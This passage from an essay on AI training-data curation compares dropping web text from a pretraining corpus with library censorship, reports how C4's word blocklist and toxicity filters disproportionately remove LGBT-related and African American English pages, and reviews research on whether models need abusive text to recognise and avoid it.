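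Harlan's opinion supports the limited conclusion that a profanity filter may have a political effect even if its designer had no political purpose, and that someone should measure any such effect. It does not show that a developer must keep profanity, because it limits what a state may punish, and a company choosing training text punishes no one. Harlan also pointed out that people in the courthouse could avert their eyes. A model can't do the same in ordinary pretraining, which adjusts it towards whatever is in the text.

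### Where the library comparison fails

Asheim's censor wrongs adults by deciding for them what they may read. Leaving *Ulysses* out of a language model's training data doesn't restrict anyone's freedom to read, because the model is not a library patron, but it might restrict the freedom of people who later use the model.

This difference makes it easier to defend judging a text by its effect. Asheim distrusted such judgements about books in 1953 because there was almost no evidence of how books affected their readers. Researchers can measure how training text affects a model, as Trhlik and colleagues did for stereotyping, so a curator who removes text because of its effect can base that decision on experimental evidence.

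In some respects a model's users are worse off than library patrons. A patron can search the catalogue, find that a book is missing and ask the librarian to order it. A chatbot's user has no catalogue to search, and the answers read smoothly even if the training data left out a whole school of thought, so the user has no reason to ask what is missing.

Secrecy also changes the comparison between removing text and never including it. Weissbord and McGreal (1990), in *Moral Autonomy, Censorship, and the Enlightened Community*, describe three ways a government can manipulate a library: buying books that favour one ideology, putting disapproving labels on books, and taking books away. They consider removal more harmful than biased buying because the public sees it happen and may come to regard the book as forbidden. Biased buying is gradual and hard to notice, so it provokes little protest. Removing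 text from a training corpus is just as hard to notice, so it attaches no public stigma to the text but also gives no one an occasion to object.

A page that a filter drops from a corpus is still on the web, just as a reader is free to look elsewhere when Asheim's librarian says only "I will not circulate it." A user can paste the page into a conversation, and an assistant with a search tool may find it. Ball and Hackemann note that information missing from pretraining can reach a model's answers through later training or context that someone supplies. These remedies mostly help people who already know what to look for.

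Scale makes a developer's curation harder to defend than a librarian's. A library's choices affect one community, and the next town's librarian may choose differently. But a single corpus can influence answers given to millions of people, and a few companies make most of the widely used models. Wang and Göksel add that developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, so a gap in one corpus may pass to later models.

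The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, tested leading models from five companies for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It found them significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. It warned that users may be experiencing infringements of free speech "by proxy", whether or not anyone had designed the models that way. The finding is about the models' answers and does not by itself show that their training data is the cause.

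A library makes a book available by buying one copy. One copy of a text in a training corpus may have no effect on the model, as Gu and colleagues' experiments with rare facts suggest. A developer could therefore truthfully say that the corpus includes a viewpoint even if that viewpoint appears too rarely for the model to learn it.

### Chang's argument against filtering before training

A different objection to filtering concerns what it does to the model's abilities. In a section headed "Pre-Training Censorship", Chang (2024), in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models*, argues that censoring data before training could limit a model's intellectual capacity or even "completely obliterate it". The computer scientist compares it to the Qin emperor's burning of books and burial of scholars in China around 213 BC. Chang opposes censorship imposed by governments, but thinks that if there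 must be some, it should come after training. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Filtering before training removes undesirable text, so the model sees few or no examples of it.
2. A classifier that lacks examples of one kind of text cannot place the boundary between that kind and another accurately.
3. A language model recognises undesirable text in the way such a classifier does, using examples from pretraining.
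4. Post-training can teach a model to avoid undesirable text only if the model can recognise it.

Filtering text out of the training data therefore makes a model harder to control later, because the model may be unable to recognize the text its developers wanted it to avoid.

Filters vary in how many of the examples they remove. Soldaini and colleagues' filter, for example, left a good deal of abuse in Dolma. The premise that filtering removes all the examples fits nearly complete removal much better than ordinary filtering.

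Chang bases the claim about boundaries on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups with a line as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Suppose comments are scored for rudeness from 0 to 10, with harmless examples at 1, 2 and 3 and abusive ones at 7, 8 and 9. The boundary falls at 5, halfway between 3 and 7. If a curator removes the abusive examples at 7 and 8, the boundary moves to 6, halfway between 3 and 9, and the classifier now accepts an abusive comment that scores 5.5. If the curator also removes the example at 9, there is no second group to separate from the first. The claim is therefore sound for this type of classifier, though other methods learn from one group alone and flag whatever looks unlike it.

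The argument depends on the empirical claim that a language model needs examples of abuse in its pretraining data to detect abuse, as a classifier needs them in its training data. But a language model learns to predict text rather than sort it into two groups, so it may learn what a slur is from a dictionary, a news report or a history of racism without reading pages of abuse. Several groups have tested the claim by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text and comparing how well they detect abuse.

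Post-training data often include harmful requests and examples of bad answers, so a model may first be trained on undesirable text at that stage. Whether a few thousand such examples can replace what the model would have learned in pretraining is also an empirical question.

Chang also offers weaker arguments. Chang cites a study of 204 image-recognition models under 213 test conditions, which found that diverse training data make models more robust. This supports using varied data, but it does not show that abusive text in particular is necessary. Chang also suggests that authoritarian regimes struggle to build accurate models because they understand too little of what they suppress, but the Oversight Board lists models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among the most used in the world. The comparison with book burning is also weak, because a filter leaves the original text intact.

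Chang's argument does not depend on calling filtering "censorship". If its empirical premise is true, even a well-intentioned filter would damage the model. A censor's filter might still be objectionable even if the premise is false and the model's abilities stay intact. The argument also applies only to removing text, since labelled or rewritten text can still give examples of what to avoid or describe it.

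### One essay and four reasons

Suppose a blogger writes a furious essay against a government's plan to bring back conscription and swears in nearly every paragraph. Four developers each delete a copy of it from a training corpus. The first does so because the corpus contains another identical copy, and the second because they remove pages with a lot of swearing. The third deletes it because they disagree with its thesis, and the fourth because the defence ministry complained.

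Losing one essay would make almost no difference to a large model, and the last three developers are missing the same text. But a reason for leaving out one text usually works as a rule that applies to others too. We can tell the reasons apart by changing one detail at a time and asking what would have happened. In the table, we assume that the ministry objects to the essay's position, not its language.

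| What we change | Duplicate | Swearing | Thesis | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One copy stays | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| The blogger makes the same case calmly | One copy stays | Stays | Removed | Removed |
| The blogger swears just as much in favour of conscription | One copy stays | Removed | Stays | Stays |
| The ministry withdraws its complaint | One copy stays | Removed | Removed | Stays |

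Deleting a duplicate of an essay is curation, since the essay remains in the corpus. But removing copies can be political. If 10,000 people post the same protest letter and a filter keeps one, the corpus no longer shows how many people agreed with it.

Removing the essay for its swearing is curation by manner, with the risk that Harlan described. The developer may also have mixed motives, and may have noticed the swearing only after disliking the argument. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Board of Education v. Pico*, which Weissbord and McGreal discuss. A New York school board had removed nine books from its libraries, calling them "anti-American, anti-Christian" and "just plain filthy". The court's divided ruling would have allowed removal for pervasive vulgarity or educational unsuitability, but not if the decisive reason was to deny students ideas that the board disliked. The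 corresponding test for the essay is whether the developer also removes equally profane essays on the other side.

Removing a page for its thesis is censoring, even if a private company does it legally. A developer who removes a page for naming Copenhagen as the capital of France is not censoring in this sense, because that is an error and not a position in a dispute. People can disagree about which claims are errors, and a developer who dislikes an opinion may be tempted to classify it as an error.

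In the ministry's case, the pressure comes from a state, which can punish a refusal. Asheim does not hold librarians responsible for decisions the law makes for them, but he regards a legal ban as the purest form of censorship. He is stricter with librarians who reject a book because they expect trouble, and calls that censorship too. By the same reasoning, a developer who drops the essay in case the ministry complains is censoring on the ministry's behalf.

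Outsiders can rarely observe motives, but they can look for records. In *Minarcini v. Strongsville*, another case that Weissbord and McGreal describe, a US appeals court read the minutes of a school board that had removed novels by Kurt Vonnegut and Joseph Heller. The minutes called Vonnegut's writing "completely sick", and the court concluded that the board had acted because it found the content objectionable. A corpus can have comparable records, such as the filter's code, its word lists, the instructions given to its classifiers and samples of what it removed. With these, an outsider could put the following questions to any decision to leave text out:

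- Would the text have stayed if it had argued the opposite in the same language?
- Would it have stayed if it had argued the same thing politely?
- Did anyone outside the development team ask for its removal, and could the developer have refused?
- Does the viewpoint remain in the corpus in its holders' own words, and often enough for a model to learn it?
- Did the rule remove more from one side of a dispute than from the other, and did anyone check?
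- Can people who disagree with the rule find out what it is and challenge it?

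## Word blocklists and what they remove besides profanity

In 2019, Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, to train a model called T5. They removed every page that contained a word from a fixed list. Both the list and the crawl are public, so other researchers could rebuild this widely used corpus without that rule and check what the filter had removed and from whom.

### A list written for search suggestions

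*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how the team cleaned a web crawl from April 2019. Most of the crawl was menus, error messages, gibberish and copies, so the team used simple rules to find natural English. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and pages with at least five sentences. They removed any page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in computer code and rare in prose. They also removed "any page that contained any word" on a list of bad language. Their stated reason was that offensive language, like source code and placeholder text, was unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarising.

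The list came from Shutterstock, which licenses stock images. Its staff used the list to filter the suggestions that appear while a customer types a search. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), they say they chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They call the choice subjective, offer versions in more than two dozen languages, and invite readers to add words.

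Wrongly blocking a search suggestion does little harm, since a customer who wants pictures for a sex education leaflet can still type the whole word. C4, however, drops the whole page if it contains a listed word. The English list includes plain words such as "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs and obscenities, so the filter removes the leaflet along with advertisements for pornography.

A rule that removes every page containing a listed word is also more likely to remove long pages. If a listed word appears by chance once in every 10,000 words of ordinary prose, a 400-word page has about a 4% chance of containing one, and a 4,000-word page about 33%. The corpus totals fit this pattern. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens in a version of C4 without the blocklist, and 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens in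 the standard version. The list removed less than 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

### What was on the missing pages

Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed and used a clustering program to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The other 69% of pages may still include harmful ones, because the groups reflect subject matter, and a page about politics may be full of slurs.

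The researchers then tested whether the list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned particular groups of people. They searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and for each set they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and the removal:

PMI = log( P(removed, given the mention) / P(removed) )

Among the terms measured, the blocklist was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "heterosexual". It was less likely to remove pages that mentioned racial and ethnic terms.

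That result could simply mean that many pages with these words are pornographic, so the team read a sample of 50. Among removed pages that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or sexual, and among those that mentioned "gay", 36% were not. Most of the sampled pages were therefore ones that a curator might well want to drop, and with so few pages, either figure could be off by ten points or more. But the harmless pages included discussions of dating and same-sex marriage. ("Same-sex" itself contains a listed word, which may be why.)

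The list also misses a lot of abuse. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can use innuendo to write hateful or lewd text without any of the listed words.

### How a dialect's share fell

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. To estimate how the blocklist affected text in this dialect, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, along with the tweets' locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. They labeled each page in C4 with its most probable dialect according to this model.

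| Dialect label | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

By these figures, the first dialect's share of pages fell from roughly 0.11% to 0.07%, a loss of more than a third. C4 has 365 million pages, and 0.07% of that is about 256,000. If these are the 58% that the list left in place, there were about 441,000 before, or 0.11% of the 395 million pages in the version without the blocklist.

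Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, later counted the pages directly, using the same dialect model. They found 447,032 pages in African American English without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, compared with 42% in the earlier study.

The dialect model makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of African American English who had studied linguistics checked about a thousand of the texts for Deas and colleagues. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9, where it was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The removal rates therefore describe pages that this model classifies as the dialect, many of which are not written in it.

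Some independent evidence supports the finding that the blocklist removes real dialect text. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that they were less frequent in the version with the blocklist. One likely reason is that the list includes a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use without offence.

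The blocklist explains only part of the rarity of African American English, because the dialect's share was already tiny without it. Among the corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, the education-focused FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share, with only 0.0009% of its pages labeled as the dialect, less than a fiftieth of C4's share. They also tested 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English.

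### Scoring whole pages for toxicity

A program that scores the whole text might filter better than one that matches words. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind scored every page in C4 with the Perspective API. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the full corpus and on three filtered versions, then tested them with *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

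| Highest score allowed | Pages kept | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening | With no opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic. The mildest filter produced about half of the total improvement on toxic prompts while removing 15% of the pages. The strictest removed 78%, although only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or higher. Since the score is a probability, most of the text the strictest filter removed was probably harmless according to the API's scores.

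Filtering made the models worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 7% on the pages least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Overall, the model performed about as well as a model a third its size trained on all of C4.

Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for some groups and dialects than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

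The scoring program had a weakness much like the word list's. Among continuations from the model with the strictest filter that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring continuations from strongly filtered models to be harmless. So past a certain point, lowering the score further may mainly teach the model to avoid certain subjects.

Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering the model's output instead of its training data. They had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations and used another classifier to pick an acceptable one. This cut the toxicity rates to 31%, 5% and 1%, lower than with the strictest training filter, and the loss rose by similar small amounts for every group.

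However, a small rise in loss does not show that an output filter is fair. If the filter accepts at least a fraction ε of what the model writes, the loss per token on a passage of n tokens can rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n

For a 100-token passage and a filter that accepts at least 1%, the gap in loss can be at most 0.046. A filter could reject nearly everything about women and still stay under this limit, so a small gap does not rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

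Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same side effect in GPT-2 with four other methods, including further training on non-toxic comments. Their test separated dialect from content better than the others because it compared non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English with African American English versions of the same tweets. The methods that changed the model's predictions made the African American English versions disproportionately harder to predict. The original model's perplexity was about three times higher on those versions than on the white-aligned ones, and with one method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times higher.

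Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the comments that people label as toxic. Labellers unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for rudeness. Since much abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are also more common in toxic comments than in ordinary ones. A classifier trained on these labels learns that the words themselves predict toxicity.

### Filters in recent models

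The 2021 studies tested filters that are now old. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) examined 55 technical reports on language models for how developers now remove harmful text. It found eight approaches, including word lists, lists of banned web addresses, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. It also found that developers had become less open. The reports for several well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention such filtering, and others described it in very general terms. Similarly, in Beam's 2026 safety section, Reflection names the kinds of content it filtered but gives no terms or cut-off scores.

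Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples from an August 2024 web crawl. They identified the people named in each sample, looked up their gender and origin in the public database Wikidata, and calculated what share of the mentions each filter would remove. They used "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

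| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
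| Quality, modelled on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

With each of the word lists and toxicity classifiers, a group of women had the highest removal rate, though the difference was negligible for the Perspective API. Part of the gap comes from the filters working as intended, since the Western women whose mentions they removed most often were pornographic actors, who were not among the most frequently mentioned Western women in the samples. The study does not separate this effect from the loss of harmless mentions. Its figures also count only the sentences that a filter flagged, while C4's rule drops the whole page and so would remove more.

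The filters removed different text. The Shutterstock list most often matched sexual words. The Hatebase list, which targets hate speech, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", which could easily appear in a biography or a page about the history of slavery. The two quality filters removed far more text than the others but little of the abusive text. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged.

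More recent filters use language models, which can take context into account. A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested three "guardrails", language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers normally use them to check a chatbot's conversations. The three came from Meta, Alibaba and an academic project, and each had around eight billion parameters.

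The guardrails agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with the other three older filters in the test. Their agreement scores with the list were 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also flagged sentences about some groups more often than others. Meta's guardrail flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 30.1% and 19.4%.

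Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the older filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates for ordinary text. In that set, the Shutterstock list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, so the guardrails may have been reacting to a larger share of sexual material. The same problem affects the study's most striking figure, a flag rate of 95.9% for mentions of Central Americans, because the Shutterstock list had flagged 99.3% of those sentences.

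Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the older filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences that some systems flagged and others didn't, so these figures probably overstate how often people would overrule the filters. The students agreed with each other about 85% of the time.

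The newer systems pose a risk of their own because a language model can recognise an argument and remove it, whereas a word list can suppress one only by accident. None of the older filters flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as future voters, but all three guardrails labelled it unsafe. The annotators kept such sentences because removing them would lose a political point of view.

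### Selection with the effects of censorship

C4's blocklist is not censorship under the definition used earlier, which requires someone to remove text because of its viewpoint. The team wanted clean English for a set of language tasks, and nothing suggests that it objected to same-sex marriage or to African American English. The blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, whether the page supports or opposes same-sex marriage.

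An angry opponent of conscription can make the same argument without swearing, but someone writing about sexual health cannot avoid the word "sex", because it names the topic. The blocklist included plain names for things as well as obscenities, so it treated some topics as profanity. People who write a lot about those topics lost more of their pages, along with the views expressed on them. Stranisci and colleagues mention sex educators and gay and transgender writers among those whose harmless pages such lists suppress.

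Asheim attributed this mistake to censors, who condemn a whole work for a single word. C4's developers made it at the scale of 30 million pages, though they had no quarrel with the works themselves. Developers who use the list unchanged today still aren't trying to suppress a view, but they have been able to know what it removes since Dodge and colleagues published their results in 2021.

### In defence of lists

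Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text. Blocklists are easy to apply, though, because a program only has to look for matching words, and nobody has to label examples or train a classifier.

Blocklists are also easy to inspect. Anyone can read the Shutterstock list, dispute an entry and rerun the filter without it, which is how we know about its faults. A commercial scoring service is harder to check, and *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) adds that outsiders cannot reproduce its results. Replacing a list with an undisclosed classifier could reduce the errors but make the remaining ones impossible to find.

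Blocklists do remove pornography and the spam that advertises it, and they may also reduce toxic output. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, without a prompt, the model trained on C4 produced toxic text in 16% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-2, whose training data was not filtered with a blocklist. With a toxic prompt, the rates were 87% and 88%. The models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the blocklist made the model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted and did little to stop it from continuing toxic text.

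A word list can catch nearly all the text it targets and still flag a lot of unrelated text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find texts about dangerous biology. The list caught about 98% of them, but only 44% to 58% of the texts it flagged, depending on the test set, were about dangerous biology. Tice and colleagues used a list meant to catch every text about hostile AI in their test set, and it also flagged documents about ecology, software and government. Such a list works well as a first pass that selects texts for a slower program or a person to judge.

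### What a better rule would look at

The simplest improvement is to measure what proportion of a page's words are on the blocklist. Arnett and colleagues report that the makers of the ROOTS corpus removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. A 2% cut-off, for example, would keep a 3,000-word article on contraception that uses "sex" ten times (0.3%) and remove a 100-word advertisement that uses listed words ten times (10%). It could still remove the bicycle-repair thread if its members swore in every sentence.

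A better rule would also consider what a word means in context. In one collection of old American newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", and every one referred to a female dog or another animal. A classifier trained on modern web comments does not solve this problem. When they tried one on historical text, it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "army" and "fear".

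The most useful distinction may be between discussing something harmful and promoting it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) call pages that discuss harm "topical" and pages that promote it "toxic". A guide to recovering from an eating disorder is topical, while a page that encourages one is toxic. They estimate that 2.1% to 4.1% of pages in common web corpora are toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% are topical. A filter that cannot distinguish the two could therefore remove more discussion of harm than promotion of it.

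Mendu and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o to make this distinction and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. Of the pages GPT-4o flagged as toxic, 87% were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. The corresponding figures for the Perspective API were 80% and 51%. They then used GPT-4o's labels to train a much smaller classifier that could process a large corpus with little compute.

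Both systems had trouble with news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. For hate and violence, GPT-4o also labeled as toxic only 59% of the pages that the small classifier did, and the classifier found 44% of the pages that GPT-4o labeled toxic. A developer who relied on the classifier would remove some journalism about hatred and keep a good deal of hateful text.

A curator can limit the harm from such errors by keeping some of the pages that score badly. Arnett and colleagues score texts from 0 to 3 for violence and four kinds of discrimination, giving a 0 to texts that describe prejudice objectively. They keep mildly toxic texts with a content warning and have a language model rewrite the worst ones.

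A curator can measure whose text a filter would remove before applying it. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often a word list flags text about different groups. Dodge and colleagues compared removal rates by dialect using only two versions of the corpus and an existing, imperfect dialect model. Soldaini and colleagues tested Dolma's toxicity classifier on several dialects of English, a check that Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception among the reports they surveyed.

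## Recognising bad language without using it

Chang argues that a model must be trained on abusive text to recognise abuse. If so, even a filter that removed such text without error would leave the model unable to recognise it. Developers use language models to moderate forums and to screen the output of other models, and a model that cannot recognise abuse is no use for either.

### Representing a pattern and producing it

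A language model can recognise abusive language without being disposed to produce it, much as a forum moderator knows many insults but rarely uses them at work. A model represents a pattern such as abuse if a simple classifier, given only the model's activations, can reliably tell abusive text from other text. It is disposed to produce abuse in a given context if it gives abusive continuations a high probability there. Researchers measure recognition by having the model, or a classifier attached to it, sort texts. They measure production by scoring text that the model writes.

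Pretraining on abusive rants teaches a model to recognise abuse but also makes it more likely to produce abuse in similar settings, so removing the rants should make the model both worse at recognising abuse and less likely to produce it. But other text, such as a moderator's warning, can teach a model to recognise abuse without teaching it to be abusive, and post-training can stop a model from insulting people while leaving its knowledge of insults intact.

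### What filtering did to recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both effects. They made versions of C4 (without its blocklist) by removing pages that scored above one of five toxicity thresholds, then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on them. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and had it classify new examples.

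Models trained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. The labelled examples did not close the gap, which gives Chang's premise some support. On every test set, the best classifier was a model trained on a corpus with the least toxic pages removed instead of the most toxic ones.

Unlike the BabyLM researchers, Longpre and colleagues did not control for the loss of data. That loss is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because a quality filter improved recognition even when it removed 55% of the text. The same filter also made the models write more toxic text. In these corpora, the more toxic documents had higher quality scores on average.

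The models became only slightly worse at recognising toxic language. When Longpre and colleagues left all books out of the Pile, another public corpus, toxic output fell by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. Books made up only 7% of the Pile but contained much of its profanity and sexual content. On one set of hate speech, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 87.1%. The filtered models also did worse on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter, which kept 61% of C4, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average.

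### Adding 4chan on purpose

Longpre and colleagues measured the models' toxic output before any attempt to reduce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned to recognise abuse well is easier to correct afterwards.

The researchers start from a common theory that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers in its activations. A model has many more concepts than numbers, so the directions of unrelated concepts have to overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept. They measure overlap as the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions that are identical or exactly opposite.

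If the direction for abuse overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for medical terms, pushing the activations 10 units away from abuse also pushes them 8 units away from medical terms, and the model may get worse at medical questions. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push would move them only 2 units away from medical terms.

A tiny model let the researchers watch entanglement change. It had 12 patterns to learn but only four numbers in which to represent them. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

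√( (N − M) / ((N − 1) M) )

which is 0.43 for this model, so some entanglement was unavoidable. Patterns that were rare in the training data began with more entanglement than the others, whose average was about 0.8. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, their entanglement fell towards that average. If abuse behaves in the same way, a corpus with hardly any abuse would leave the concept badly entangled with others.

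For the main experiment, the group trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive posts. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The group trained each version twice.

More 4chan text made the models steadily better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount slightly improved their scores on general exam questions. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, one of the small units that pass information between tokens. The classifiers' average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 points higher for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none. The difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with unusually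 high accuracy, which are the ones that matter for correction.

The correction method was steering, in which a program shifts the activations of the 30 selected heads away from toxicity by a weak, medium or strong amount while the model writes. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from two collections. One of these, ToxiGen, contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering reduced the model's general ability.

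| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

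Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone, but with any given amount of steering it was less toxic. The same amount of steering raised the 4chan model's loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. The 4chan model's advantage then remains large on ToxiGen but shrinks on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering does about as well as the C4 model with strong steering, at nearly the same loss.

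Other corrections gave mixed results. A prompt asking for respectful language lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 29.1, compared with 32.1 for the C4 model. Fine-tuning on example answers gave the two models similar scores, 37.6 for the 4chan model and 39.3 for the C4 model. Training on pairs of better and worse answers gave scores of 27.5 and 38.9, with almost equal loss. Steering helped most when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. With more 4chan text, the steered model's toxicity rose again but stayed below the C4 model's.

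Li, Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer on whether to filter toxic text. Their models were small and trained on little text by current standards, they tried only a few ways of correcting them, and they scored the output with an automatic tool that has known biases. The two sources are also extremes, since C4 contains very little abuse and 4chan is about as abusive as a large forum gets. An ordinary web corpus lies somewhere between, so it may already contain enough abuse for a model to form the concept. The experiment is a reason to doubt the strictest filters, but it does not show that developers should seek out more abusive text.

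### Labelling text as good or bad

A curator can keep abuse in the corpus and label it as abuse, instead of relying on steering to correct the model after it has learned it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, called the simplest version of this conditional training. A program scores each piece of text by how well it fits people's preferences, and the model learns to predict the text given a label for its score. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the label for a good score.

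The printer example shows why this works even with an imperfect scorer. Of 1,000 sentences beginning "This printer is", 60 continue with a swear word. Suppose the scorer labels 50 of these as bad, along with 10 of the 940 clean ones. A swear word then appears in 50 of the 60 sentences labelled "bad" (83%) and 10 of the 940 labelled "good" (about 1.1%). Deleting the 60 sentences labelled "bad" would also bring the rate down to about 1.1%, but the model would have seen only 10 examples of swearing at printers instead of 60.

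In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, conditional training cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, including when an adversary chose the prompts, and the models did as well as ordinary ones on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes that two of the five methods compared each did better than conditional training in one respect. Plain filtering gave better results on a programming test, and a method that directly lowers the probability of bad text stood up better to adversarial prompts designed to produce toxic output. The thesis also mentions later work that reduced toxicity by labelling only a fraction of the corpus.

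Li, Chen and colleagues included two labelling methods in their comparison, one that attached a toxicity score to each text and one that described it in words as toxic or non-toxic. Both roughly halved the model's score on ToxiGen, to between 19 and 22, but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts.

### One rude post, five ways

Later methods do more than attach a label. Suppose someone on the bicycle forum replied, "Your chain's too bloody long, you pillock. Take out two links and the damn thing will shift." The table shows what a model would train on under each method if the method's classifier flagged this reply.

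| Method | What the model sees |
|---|---|
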